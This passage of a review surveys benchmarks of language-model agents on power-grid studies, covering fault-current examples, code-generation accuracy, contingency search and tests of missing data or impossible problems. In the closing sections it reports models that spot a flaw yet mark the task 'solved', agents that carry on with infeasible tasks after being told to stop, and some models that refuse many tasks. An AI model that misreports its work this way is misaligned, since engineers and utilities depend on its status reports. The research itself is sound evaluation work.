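Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026), in *VeraGrid-Agent*, made the same comparison with seven models and 150 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. The models scored between 41.3% and 49.3% alone, and between 97.3% and 100% with a solver. With the solver, they made eight errors in 1,050 answers. In seven, the solver ran correctly but the model misused the output, for example by calculating a line's losses from one end only. In the eighth, the model did not run the solver. All the questions concerned one eight-bus feeder,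 so the near-perfect scores may not carry over to a large grid.

Correcting some errors takes a data file rather than a solver. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the 40 topology questions with GPT-5.4 after giving it verified lists of which buses connect to which. Its score rose from 70% to 97.5%. Most of its original mistakes concerned standard test grids whose connections it had to remember. It had already answered nine out of ten questions correctly when the question listed the connections.

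Their other follow-up was a design problem about where to place one to three small generators on a distribution feeder. A placement scored better if it reduced power losses and kept voltages closer to 1.0 per unit, and an answer counted only if it was the single best placement. GPT-5.4 proposed placements, a solver evaluated them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. Every method with a solver could evaluate at most ten placements in total.

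| Method | Found the best placement | Average shortfall from the best score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without a solver | 20% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 with a solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 with a solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.8% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4 with a solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% | 445 s |
| Random choices with a solver | 23% | 8.9% | 0.025 s |
| Simple rule with a solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.024 s |

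Feedback clearly helped, because five rounds beat one round with the same number of evaluations. But the simple rule, which ranked buses by their position and the load beyond them, found the best placement as often as GPT-5.4 did in two rounds, though it was further off when it missed. The limit of ten evaluations was also artificial, because at the speed of the simple methods a program could probably try all 2,278 possible placements in the largest problem in less than a minute. For a problem of this size, a utility would do better to have the agent start an exhaustive search than propose placements itself.

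Exhaustive search takes a lot of computing time when the solver is slow or there are millions of combinations, and then the choice of what to calculate matters a great deal. In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the 20 most dangerous double outages on a 39-bus grid. Each agent could check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, though its results varied widely between operating points. A fixed rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%, and GPT-5.5 had a tool that produced the same ranking.

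Konjicija and Peleš saw a milder version of the problem when they asked four models to test single-line outages systematically on a 200-bus grid. All four identified the same line as the most critical. Three also found an outage that left the grid with no workable solution, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped after seven of its 20 permitted rounds without finding it.

### Grading the work behind the answer

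Huang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of models with and without tools. They assembled 519 tasks from eight existing benchmarks, on networks of 4 to 9,241 buses. The easiest tasks require running one study on a published network. Harder ones require changing the network first, or finding the most heavily loaded line and taking it out of service. The hardest require modifying an optimization problem to reflect a written requirement.

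A system earns what Huang and colleagues call a strict pass only if its answer is within tolerance and its recorded work shows that the required study ran on the required grid state. The record is needed because a correct number could have come from memory or from the wrong grid state.

In one task, the system has to rebuild an operating point of a 14-bus grid by switching off one generator, setting the demand at eleven buses and adjusting the remaining generators. It then reports the voltage at bus 9, which should be within 0.001 of 0.904925 per unit. A system that forgets one of the changes does not get a strict pass, even if it reports 0.905, which is within tolerance.

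The score combines three averages over the tasks:

E = 0.25 c + 0.25 A + 0.5 P

P is the share of strict passes and A is the share of correct answers. The third term, c, gives wrong answers partial credit for closeness. It is 1 for an answer within tolerance. For any other numerical answer *a*, it is 1 − |a − g| / max(|g|, 1), or zero if that is negative, where *g* is the right answer. On the 14-bus task, a wrong guess of 0.95 would score 0.24 out of 1 overall, while a correct answer without verified work scores 0.5. The partial credit inflates the scores of models without tools, since many of the answers are voltages near 1.0.

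The systems differed in how they computed the numbers. Grid Studio, the company's own product, calls established solvers. Codex CLI and Claude Code had Python with general mathematics libraries but no power-system solver, so they had to write their own. Power-Agent is Claude Code equipped with pandapower, ready-made tools, and written instructions for common studies.

| System | What computed the numbers | Score | Passes on the 109 tasks above 2,000 buses |
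|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Studio | Established solvers | 99.9% | 108 |
| Power-Agent | pandapower, mostly through the agent's own scripts | 99.4% | 106 |
| Codex CLI | Programs written by the agent | 99.4% | 90 |
| Claude Code | Programs written by the agent | 85.4% | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 sol alone | The language model | 40.8% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | The language model | 28.3% | 0 |

Codex CLI and Power-Agent have the same overall score, but Codex CLI failed 19 large-network tasks and Power-Agent failed three. The overall score barely reflects this difference because it is an average of eight benchmark scores. All of Codex CLI's failures were in one benchmark, which supplies 352 of the 519 tasks but counts for only an eighth of the average. For a utility with a large network, the last column of the table is the most relevant.

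Claude Code and Power-Agent ran on the same language model, so the difference between them came from the added software and instructions. Huang and colleagues did not test the two additions separately, but pandapower plausibly accounts for much of the difference. An agent that writes a new solver for each task can introduce a new error each time, and a reviewer would have to read that code before trusting its results. With an established solver, the reviewer can concentrate on the inputs.

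The comparison has serious limits. Huang and colleagues built Grid Studio, the winning system, and wrote 130 of the 519 questions. When a benchmark required a study that Grid Studio did not yet support, they extended its tools and ran that benchmark again. They also verified Grid Studio's work by replaying its tool calls, while the coding agents had to report complete solved states. These choices could easily account for the half-point gap between Grid Studio and the next two systems.

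They are much too small to explain the gap between the systems with tools and the models without them, but that gap is also hard to interpret. When a network was too large for the prompt, a model without tools received only the question, so it had little chance of passing. Fable 5.1 refused 115 tasks and ran out of room on another 170, so its score of 28.3% is a poor measure of how well it calculates.

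### Short problems and the surrounding software

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers more of the profession with smaller problems. Its 41 families of tasks span eight areas, including fault currents, relay settings, generator scheduling, power quality and wind forecasts. The agent reads a task file and writes its answer in a fixed format. An ordinary program then recalculates the result and checks it against the physical limits, with a tolerance of 0.1% for exact calculations. The agent's explanation doesn't count toward the score.

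In June 2026, the two leading agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Cursor's agent with its own Composer 2.5 model, both averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the published cases. Trashchenkov also generated a fresh case for each family, which the models could not have seen in training. Codex scored 0.995 on these and Cursor 1.000, so there is no sign that they had relied on memorized answers. All three agents in this round, including one with a free DeepSeek model, failed the same task, scheduling electric-car batteries during an outage.

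With one case per family, a single failure moves the average by more than 0.02, so the ranking of the top scorers is unreliable. The grading programs can also be wrong, and Trashchenkov found an error in one of them.

Weaker models varied more, and their scores depended heavily on the software around them. Trashchenkov ran four other models inside OpenCode, a general coding agent, and inside Aider, a tool for editing code. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored 0.78 in OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.93 and 0.85. All four did worse in Aider, mostly because of wrong answers rather than badly formatted ones. A utility that wants to run an open-weight model on its own machines therefore has to test the model together with the software it will use.

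One of the wrong answers was a fault current a thousand times too small, an error that confusing amperes with kiloamperes would produce. In the battery example, an error of that size would turn 40.2 kA into 40.2 A, and every breaker in the substation would appear to have ample capacity. An experienced engineer would spot the mistake at once, but a program that compares the current with the breaker's rating would accept it.

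### Feasible designs and good designs

Many engineering tasks have more than one acceptable answer. A design is feasible if it stays within all the stated limits, but it may still be needlessly expensive. Trashchenkov counts feasible and perfect answers separately. On the published cases, Codex gave a feasible answer to 40 of the 41 tasks and a perfect one to 38.

On harder problems, agents often fail to find even a feasible design. Rojas and colleagues built an agent with GPT-4o and pandapower to repair faulty grid states. It could change generator output, cut load and switch lines, and it could rerun the power flow after each attempt. It removed every violation in 17 of 39 cases. The success rate fell from 62% on a 14-bus grid to 23% on a 57-bus grid, where the agent more often ran out of permitted steps. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do much better. The agent could use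 pandapower to check whether a repair had failed, but it still had to come up with a better one itself.

Huang and colleagues' reinforcement plans had the opposite weakness: they were feasible but needlessly expensive. The costs for all five projects, averaged over two runs, were:

| Network and project | Agent alone, $ million | With an optimizer, $ million | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses, 400 MW | 151.0 | 81.6 | 46% |
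| 118 buses, 500 MW | 173.3 | 71.1 | 59% |
| 118 buses, 700 MW | 395.3 | 166.4 | 58% |
| 118 buses, 700 MW, three cases | 481.0 | 160.4 | 67% |
| 2,000 buses, 1,100 MW | 512.7 | 344.5 | 33% |

The optimizer saved the smallest share on the 2,000-bus grid, but that was still $168 million. The optimized costs may not be the lowest possible. The 700 MW project was slightly cheaper when the design had to work in three cases than when it had to work in one. If the single case is among the three, the cheaper design would have worked there too, so the optimizer did not find the lowest-cost design for that case.

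### Beyond small, well-posed tasks

Nearly all of these tasks start from a correct network model and a complete question. Huang and colleagues found that 162 questions from two of the benchmarks left out a quantity or choice that the answer depended on, and they added the missing information. When a developer's application has a gap, nobody fills it in for the agent.

Each of the 519 tasks also covers a single study, whereas a connection study combines many. Grid Studio received a strict pass on 516 of the tasks. If a connection study had 50 steps, each that reliable, and errors were independent, about one study in four would contain at least one error. Real errors tend to cluster, and a later step may expose an earlier error, so the true figure could be quite different.

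Utilities also work at a larger scale. Huang and colleagues note that utilities' planning models can have tens of thousands of buses. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) adds that industrial studies mix several tools, involve confidential data and follow strict procedures. For example, the ten-year plan of the French grid operator RTE combines 18 sets of assumptions about production and consumption. Trashchenkov's tasks, by contrast, do not require professional power-system software.

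*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) tests models on dynamic studies, which get less attention than power flows, in ten separate runs per model. In the runs that finished, all the commercial models flagged the unstable case they were meant to find.

Kemabonta, Ombuki and Abdelnour (2026), in *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow*, gave two agents a task closer to real work, a study of how a 133 MW battery and a 130 MW data center would ride through faults on a synthetic Texas grid of 2,000 buses. The study took 3.8 days and at least 63 messages from the researchers, who listed ten errors in the agents' logs and reports. Simulation software computed the voltages and currents throughout, but several of the errors still led to wrong numbers or misinterpretations of them.

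One agent's simulations ran far too slowly, so the agent changed the solver to reuse earlier calculations. This sped up most cases but produced a false voltage collapse in the light-load case. The agent also dismissed a real runaway as a numerical problem, when a generator had fallen out of step with the grid. The researchers caught both mistakes.

In the other agent's simulation, a simplified breaker model cut off the fault current too abruptly and caused a false overvoltage of 2.39 per unit. A more gradual breaker model lowered the peak to a much more believable 1.01 per unit, but Kemabonta and colleagues did not test whether the new model behaves like a real breaker.

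## Whether the right study was run

A solver computes an accurate answer for whatever grid state it receives. If an agent builds the wrong grid state, chooses the wrong type of study or reads the wrong line of the results, the answer can be unsafe even though every calculation is correct.

### A correct fault current for the wrong grid

In this invented example, a factory wants to connect an 11 MVA generator to a 10.5 kV busbar whose breakers can interrupt 25 kA. An engineer asks an agent for the highest fault current at the busbar once the generator is running.

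The per-unit calculation needs a base current, which follows from the power base, here 100 MVA, and the voltage:

I_base = 100 MVA / (√3 × 10.5 kV) = 5.50 kA

The voltage just before a fault may be above normal, so the international standard for these calculations, IEC 60909, multiplies the normal voltage by a factor c. For the highest fault current at this voltage level, c is 1.1:

I = c × I_base / Z

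Without the generator, the grid impedance is 0.25 per unit, so the current is 24.2 kA and the breakers are adequate. The generator is a second source in parallel with the grid, so it lowers the combined impedance to 0.22 per unit and raises the current to 27.5 kA, which is more than the breakers can interrupt.

If the agent fails to add the generator, it reports 24.2 kA, which is correct for the existing grid and looks plausible for the new one. A reviewer who reruns the agent's file in another solver gets the same figure.

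The agent can go wrong in other ways, most of which also give a figure below 25 kA:

| Departure from the request | What the agent does | Reported current |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong network | Adds the generator to a case in which one supply line is out for maintenance | 23.5 kA |
| Omitted change | Leaves out the generator | 24.2 kA |
| Wrong solver or type of calculation | Calculates the lowest fault current, with c = 1.0, which engineers use to check that relays are sensitive enough | 24.99 kA |
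| Wrong unit or sign | Labels the per-unit result as kiloamperes | 5.0 kA |
| Wrong result row or column | Reads the current at the far end of a cable | 14.4 kA |
| Incomplete search | Checks this busbar but not the next substation, where the generator also raises the fault current | 27.5 kA here, nothing for the other breakers |

(The maintenance case has an impedance of 0.30 per unit without the generator, and the cable adds 0.20.)

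The lowest-current calculation serves the wrong purpose, but this mistake is especially hard to spot because the agent has used the right network, included the generator and reported the right quantity in the right unit.

A wrong sign can reverse the direction of power. In the Texas study by Kemabonta and colleagues, one scenario had the battery charging at 133 MW from a weak part of a lightly loaded grid. The EMT simulations of that scenario had it discharging at 130 MW instead, so they did not test charging there. Kemabonta and colleagues disclose this in their results but do not include it in their list of ten errors. The agents did catch a related mistake when a cross-check showed that G and B, the two parts of the admittance, were swapped in an exported file.

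Sometimes the error starts with the wording of the request. During the development of Grid-Mind, Shamseldein saw the language model treat "data center" as a separate type of connection rather than as a load.

A breakdown of errors from electronics gives a rough idea of which mistakes are common. *SPARC* (2026) describes a system that uses SPICE, the standard circuit simulator, to answer questions about circuits. In about 73% of its wrong answers on two benchmarks, the simulation ran correctly but the language model had set it up wrongly or misread the output. Misread results accounted for about 30% of all wrong answers, wrong changes to the circuit for about 20%, and the wrong type of analysis for about 16%. Grid studies involve larger networks and longer procedures, so their proportions may differ.

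### PowerCodeBench: from a request to a program

Measuring how often a model runs the wrong grid study takes a lot of work, because someone has to examine the analysis behind each answer. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) did this for a sample of answers to their benchmark, PowerCodeBench.

The benchmark has 2,000 requests in plain English. For each, a language model writes a Python program that runs pandapower and prints a single value. The requests cover 15 kinds of work, including power flow, short-circuit studies and contingency analysis, on 39 networks of up to 9,241 buses. Wu and colleagues generated the requests from templates and ran a reference program for each to get the reference answer. A decimal answer counts as correct if it is within about 1% of the reference.

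There are four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Share of tasks | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 30% | Run one study with explicit changes | Double transformer 51, disconnect line 54 and give the lowest voltage |
| D2 | 30% | Run several steps with explicit changes | Find the most loaded line in an N-1 analysis, add 14 MW at bus 9, and give the highest loading with that line out |
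| D3 | 20% | Run one study after working out which equipment to change | Add a parallel circuit to the busiest line and give the loading of transformer 5 |
| D4 | 20% | Work out the equipment and run several steps | Trip the generator with the highest output, disconnect line 1066 if any line exceeds 110.1%, and give the lowest voltage |

At levels D3 and D4, a program can pick the wrong line or generator and then compute an accurate answer for it.

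Wu and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, with 1.5 to 480 billion parameters, and four mid-tier commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models had no tools, so they had to write the whole program without consulting the pandapower manual or running any code. None got more than 24% of the tasks right.

Most of these programs never finished running. Even the best open-weight model produced a working program for fewer than one task in three. Two power engineers classified 100 failures from across the test conditions. In nearly half, the program called a function or other item that does not exist, which normally stops it with an error message. Another 28 were mistakes in the procedure or the engineering logic, such as skipping a requested analysis or using the wrong network, which can happen without an error message.

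#### Supplying documentation and repairing the code

To decide what help a model needed, Wu and colleagues first gave it 2,080 short tests on the 275 documented pandapower functions and classes. The tests checked whether the model could recognize a function's name, recall how to call it, understand what it does, and use it in working code. Nearly all the open-weight models with at least 7 billion parameters scored above 90% on understanding, but none reached 50% on working code.

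A separate program predicts the ten functions each request is most likely to need. It then adds short pieces of documentation to the prompt, within a length limit, giving priority to the model's weak points. Depending on the function, a piece may contain its name, the correct way to call it, an explanation of its inputs and outputs, or a worked example. This used 41% of the prompt length needed to supply all the available documentation on the predicted functions, and accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower.

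Tailoring the documentation to each model probably contributed little. In a check on three models, Wu and colleagues replaced the measured weaknesses with a single fixed value and detected no change in accuracy. Choosing documentation that suited the request seems to have mattered much more.

The software then runs the program. If it stops with an error, the model receives the error message, along with more documentation if needed, and tries again up to three times. If the program runs but prints the wrong number, the model is told that the number is wrong but not the correct one.

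That last warning comes from the benchmark's answer key. A utility doing a new study has no answer key, although a second solver or grid measurements could sometimes replace it. The warning raised the average for the ten open-weight models only slightly, from 47.0% to 49.2%.

| Model | First attempt, no help | First attempt with documentation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13.5% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
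| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 15.1% | 56.7% | 65.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.4% | 36.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24.3% | 50.5% | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.0% | 38.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.4% | 23.2% | 32.8% |

Accuracy rose by 32 to 56 percentage points for all four commercial models and every open-weight model with at least 7 billion parameters. The best model still failed almost a third of the tasks.

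Documentation helped less when the model had to work out which equipment the request referred to. With documentation but before any repair, GPT-5.4-mini got about 61% of D1 and D2 tasks right, 41% of D3 tasks and 29% of D4 tasks. The manual explains how to disconnect a line, but the program has to run a power flow to identify the busiest line.

The remaining failures also became harder to notice. In a sample of 20 failures from models that received documentation only during repair, ten involved misuse of pandapower's functions or tables. When models had the documentation from the start, only three or four of 20 failures were of this kind, and mistakes in the procedure became the largest group. The samples are tiny, but the shift is plausible because documentation mainly prevents mistakes that stop a program.

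A utility that uses a different solver can't assume the same gains. In a small trial with OpenDSS, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B got only 15.6% of the tasks right with selected documentation. A plain search that supplied far more documentation raised this to 66.7%.

These accuracy figures are of little use for judging current agents such as Power-Agent, which can run pandapower and correct its own work. PowerCodeBench is more informative about smaller models that a utility might run on its own machines, and about the weakness of grading by the final number.

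### Right numbers from the wrong analysis

One program in PowerCodeBench had to run a DC power flow, a simplified calculation that ignores losses and voltage differences. The language model called pandapower's ordinary AC power flow with an option meant to select the DC method. Pandapower accepted the option but ignored it. An AC result can be close enough to the DC one to pass the 1% test, so an answer like this can count as correct even though the program ran the wrong study.

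Other programs used the wrong network, left out a requested change, confused a sign or an index, or read the wrong results table, and still printed a matching number. This can happen when the mistake barely affects the quantity requested. For example, a program that fails to disconnect a line in the north of a grid may still report the correct lowest voltage in the south. The omission matters if an engineer then uses the same program to find the loading of a neighboring line.

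Wu and colleagues examined 610 answers that had matched the reference number. They reran the programs and recorded which network each one used, which changes it made, which solver it ran and where the printed number came from. Automatic checks flagged 332 answers for closer inspection.

Two power engineers separately judged each flagged answer, following rules written in advance. They accepted harmless differences, such as loading the same network under another name or running an extra study. They failed a program if it simulated a different type of fault, omitted a requested change (even one with no effect on the answer), or made two unit errors that cancelled out.

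For 313 of the 332 answers, the engineers agreed on whether the program had run the wrong analysis. Rerunning the program settled the disputes that could be tested. Each verdict of a wrong analysis was then checked by trying to refute it, which could only reduce the number of failures. A review of the 278 unflagged answers found 14 more wrong analyses.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the documentation by comparing their full method with a baseline in which the model received error messages but no documentation. They looked at 170 pairs of answers in which the same model had done the same task with both methods and matched the reference number both times.

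| Models | Pairs | Requested analysis run, full method | Requested analysis run, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 32 billion parameters | 30 | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| 70 to 120 billion parameters | 40 | 90.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 405B, Qwen3-Coder 480B and Qwen3-Coder-Next | 100 | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| All | 170 | 87.6% | 65.9% |

About a third of the baseline programs ran the wrong analysis, compared with about an eighth of the full-method programs. A grader who looked only at the numbers would have rated the two methods equal on these pairs.

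The pairs leave out every task that either method failed, so they probably contain too many easy ones. A broader sample of the open-weight models' matching answers, all from the full method, gave a higher error rate, and Wu and colleagues estimate that 18.5% of such answers came from the wrong analysis. The rate was 45% for the smallest model and 15% for the group that includes Llama 405B. If the 15% rate holds for Llama 405B itself, it got the right number from the right analysis in about 59% of all tasks, ten percentage points below its reported accuracy.

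A result that does not match the reference usually indicates a mistake. Of 100 programs that ran but did not match, 89 contained errors, eight presented a correct result in the wrong form, and three responded to ambiguous requests. A matching number is much weaker evidence that the study was sound, so Huang and colleagues require more than a match for a strict pass.

### Current models and precise requests

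Newer agents can follow a precise request very reliably. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 on a synthetic grid of 10,000 buses. In one experiment, the agent added 100 MW of load to a named bus and solved for the cheapest generation. It then applied a fault to the same bus and simulated 15 seconds. In the other two experiments, it applied faults to one bus or to four.

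Each model did each experiment ten times. In all 120 sessions, the agent issued exactly the right commands and reproduced the results a person had obtained with the same software. This is a strong result for engineers who can state exactly what they want. But the sessions repeated only three tasks, and the requests specified the buses, the time of the fault, the length of the simulation and the voltage limits. The agent never had to decide which grid state an engineer had in mind.

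Two of GLM-5.3's reports still contained a mistake in reading the results. The new load lowered the voltage at its bus from 1.096 to 0.937 per unit, a drop of 0.159. The reports gave the original voltage as 0.963, which was a real solver result but belonged to another bus, the one with the lowest voltage in the grid. The drop therefore appeared to be only 0.026.

More open-ended modeling work still produces silent errors, even with stronger language models. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 build factory simulations. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a valid simulation and six ran out of tokens. The other 30 produced simulations that ran normally but gave wrong answers.

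Half of the silent errors came from one task, in which the agent stopped the machines but not the operator during the operator's break. The simulation therefore counted the break as work and showed the operator busy 94% of the time instead of 88%. In nine other attempts, the request stated that demand had doubled, and the agent doubled it again even though the starting model already included the increase. Three models had the wrong unit of time.

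A connection study could easily include the same change twice. If a planner tells an agent to add a 100 MW battery that someone already added to the network model for an earlier study, the agent could end up studying 200 MW. The file would load, the power flow might converge, and the agent would have followed the instruction literally.

Checking that a request is well formed doesn't ensure that it specifies the right study. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that turns questions about a recorded process into simulations. The system rejects a question that names an unknown worker pool, but it can't detect when the language model has picked the right pool but the wrong hours. Similarly, a grid tool can reject a bus number that doesn't exist, but it will accept the wrong bus number if that bus exists.

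Experts make such mistakes too. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira also had agents rebuild a published model of a welding workshop. The agents' versions consistently ran slower than the original, and the researchers traced the difference to an error in the original, where one step occupied the wrong crane.

### Missing comparisons and missing outages

A study can be done correctly and still omit a case needed to interpret its results. In all 44 of the slower dynamic simulations that Kemabonta and colleagues ran with the battery and data center, at least one generator fell out of step with the grid. When they repeated 15 of the simulations without the project, the same generators still fell out of step in 13. Without this comparison, the results would have seemed to rule out the project.

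In one of the other two, a generator lost synchronism only when the project was included. In the last, the run without the project ended early, so the comparison was inconclusive. The remaining 29 simulations had no counterpart without the project, so it is impossible to tell whether the project caused their failures. An agent that ran only the cases with the project would have left out half of the connection study, even if its simulations were accurate.

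When there are too many outages to simulate, an agent has to choose which ones to check. PowerAgentBench-SS, a benchmark by Mylonas and colleagues, tests both this choice and whether the agent backs its claims with simulations. Each agent can run 80 simulations to find the 20 most severe of 1,035 double outages.

The agent has two tools for ranking outages by rough estimates and another for simulating them. It submits a list of up to 20, and a hidden program then compares the list with a full search. An outage counts only if the agent both simulated and submitted it:

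evidence-backed share = (outages simulated, submitted and among the worst 20) / 20

Mylonas and colleagues ran each agent on eight versions of a 39-bus grid with different loads and generator outputs. The averages were:

| Agent or method | Outages simulated | Worst 20 found by simulation | Worst 20 found and submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
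| Command-R 35B | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Fixed rule: heavily loaded lines first | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Fixed rule without simulations | 0 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5 and Mistral Nemo backed every outage they submitted with a simulation, but they searched in the wrong places or stopped too early. Qwen3.5 simply followed one of the ranking tools, whose suggestions were hardly better than random choice. Mistral Nemo used about a third of the simulations available to it and repeated some of its requests.

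Command-R found some severe outages but submitted a list in only one of its eight runs. It therefore scored low mainly because it didn't finish the task, which a user would notice immediately. An incomplete list from GPT-5.5, however, looks finished, and a simulation supports every entry on it.

Mylonas and colleagues define a false-safe conclusion as one in which an agent treats a dangerous case as safe without a calculation to support this. They measure the share of dangerous outages that the agent did not both simulate and submit. They count the most severe 5% of outages, 52 in all, as dangerous, but the list the agent submits has room for only 20. Even a perfect list would leave out 32 of them, or 62%, so anyone who took it as complete would be badly misled.

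A full search of this small grid would take about 21 seconds at the solver speed that Konjicija and Peleš give. A network with 10,000 lines and transformers has about 50 million pairs, and one processor would need more than eleven days to search them even at that speed.

The benchmark also simplifies the physics. It uses a DC power flow and measures severity mainly by overloaded lines, so it would miss an outage that causes voltage collapse without overloading anything. None of the language models used the tool they had for reducing overloads by changing generator output.

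In PowerAgentBench-SS, the test software supplies the network, so the agent always simulates the right grid. In a real connection study, the agent may have edited the network itself. If it left out the factory's generator, it could simulate all 1,035 double outages and support every entry on its list with a result, but those results would describe the grid as it was before the generator was connected.

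## When an agent should stop and ask

An agent can also go wrong by finishing a task it should have sent back. This happens when data are missing, when the request rests on a false premise, or when no solution meets the constraints.

Suppose a factory applies to connect through a 20 MVA transformer, and the application leaves out the transformer's impedance. The agent fills in 10%, a common value for this size. That is 0.50 per unit on a 100 MVA base, and the grid upstream adds 0.10. The IEC 60909 formula then gives a fault current of 1.1 × 5.50 / 0.60 = 10.1 kA at the factory's 10.5 kV busbar, which the 12.5 kA breakers there can interrupt. But if the real impedance is 7%, the current is 13.4 kA, more than the breakers can interrupt.

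A false premise can be harder to spot because the request looks complete. One question in PS-HalluBench, a hand-written test by Chowdhury and colleagues, describes a ten-bus network in which the line between buses 7 and 10 is out of service. An unreliable report suggests that the outage has isolated bus 7. The question asks how much temporary generation the bus needs. If another line still feeds bus 7, the report is wrong, but a model that accepts it will still calculate a figure.

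In the third case, the data are complete and the premise is true. Suppose a town needs 120 MW while one of its two supply lines is out of service. The other line can carry 100 MW, and a local generator can add 10 MW. An engineer asks for the cheapest dispatch (the output of each generator) that supplies the whole town within the limits. No such dispatch exists, and the agent should report that the town is 10 MW short. If the agent instead lowers the demand to 110 MW or raises the line's rating, the solver will return a dispatch for a different problem from the one the engineer posed.

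Konjicija and Peleš note that the lack of a solution may be a study's most important result, since it often points to a potential blackout. But some network models in *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) had no solution because their parameters were imprecise, not because the real grid could not work. An agent that has only the model file often can't tell which of these is the cause, so it has to ask someone who knows the grid.

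### Recognizing missing data and false premises

PS-HalluBench's questions on missing data and false premises include some ordinary ones, so a model can't score well by always refusing.

| Type of question | Number | Correct, average of ten models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential data missing | 21 | 41.4% | 30.0–52.9% |
| Data sufficient | 19 | 77.9% | 70.0–85.8% |
| Premise false | 32 | 54.7% | 46.3–62.8% |
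| Premise valid | 8 | 57.5% | 35.0–81.3% |

One of the unanswerable questions is which way active power flows on a lossless line with voltage magnitudes of 1.00 and 1.01 per unit at its two ends. The direction depends on the voltage angles, which the question does not give.

GPT-5.4 did much better than the average, scoring 87.5% in both categories, or 35 of 40 questions in each. Those scores combine answerable and unanswerable questions. Even if all five of its errors in the missing-data category were on unanswerable questions, it would still have recognized 16 of the 21, or 76%. Each model's score is a rough estimate because there were so few questions and the model answered each only once.

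The prompts did not tell the models to abstain or to challenge a premise. A utility would presumably add such an instruction, but agents don't reliably follow one. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible by removing a software tool that every successful run had used. They told the agents to judge first whether the task was feasible and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5 carried on in 23.5% of cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 73.9%. Human reviewers checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible, so in a few cases the agents may have been right to continue. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate of carrying on from 54.6% to 17.5%.

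These were general tasks, such as retail and airline service, but the same situation can arise in a grid study. For example, Grid-Mind has no breaker check, so it should decline a request for one.

### Noticing a flaw and still reporting success

A model may notice that a problem is impossible and still mark it as solved. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of solid mechanics problems. The problems concern beams, a buckling strip, spinning turbine disks and disks shrunk onto shafts, and none involves a power grid.

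Each pair had a valid version and an impossible version that differed in a single value or assumption, such as a load above the one at which the beam collapses. Two independent solution methods had to agree on every valid answer to within one part in a million. The models had no tools, and the prompt did not warn them about flaws. Each reply had to end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it withheld a required answer.

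Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Models that were better at solving valid problems didn't always reject more impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible versions and Opus 4.8 only seven. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten impossible versions and 14 valid ones, always because it said the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model found the flaw.

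Three recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems they were given. In all 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw. In 11 of them, it then corrected the problem, answered the corrected version and marked the original as "solved".

In one case, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down. The loads should lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem states that a gauge shows the end 2.84 mm lower. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, ignored the gauge and reported "solved". A program that reads only the status will miss this, unlike an engineer who reads the whole reply. In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared in the running text but not in the structured answer.

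Eight of the 12 failures came from this one type of beam problem, where ignoring the gauge is a natural fix, so the pattern may be less general than it looks. AI raters labeled what each reply recognized, and no human experts checked their labels.

A connection study gives an agent many opportunities to resolve conflicting inputs without asking. An application may request 100 MW when the listed inverters total only 80 MW. If the agent studies 80 MW, explains this on page six of its report and sets the status to "complete", the utility's workflow software could issue an approval for 100 MW.

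Changing the answer format made a large difference. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models, replacing the "cannot solve" status with "flawed" and asking the models to name the type of defect and give a reason. The table shows the results with the old format, then the new one.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12, then 30 of 30 | 28, then 30 of 30 |
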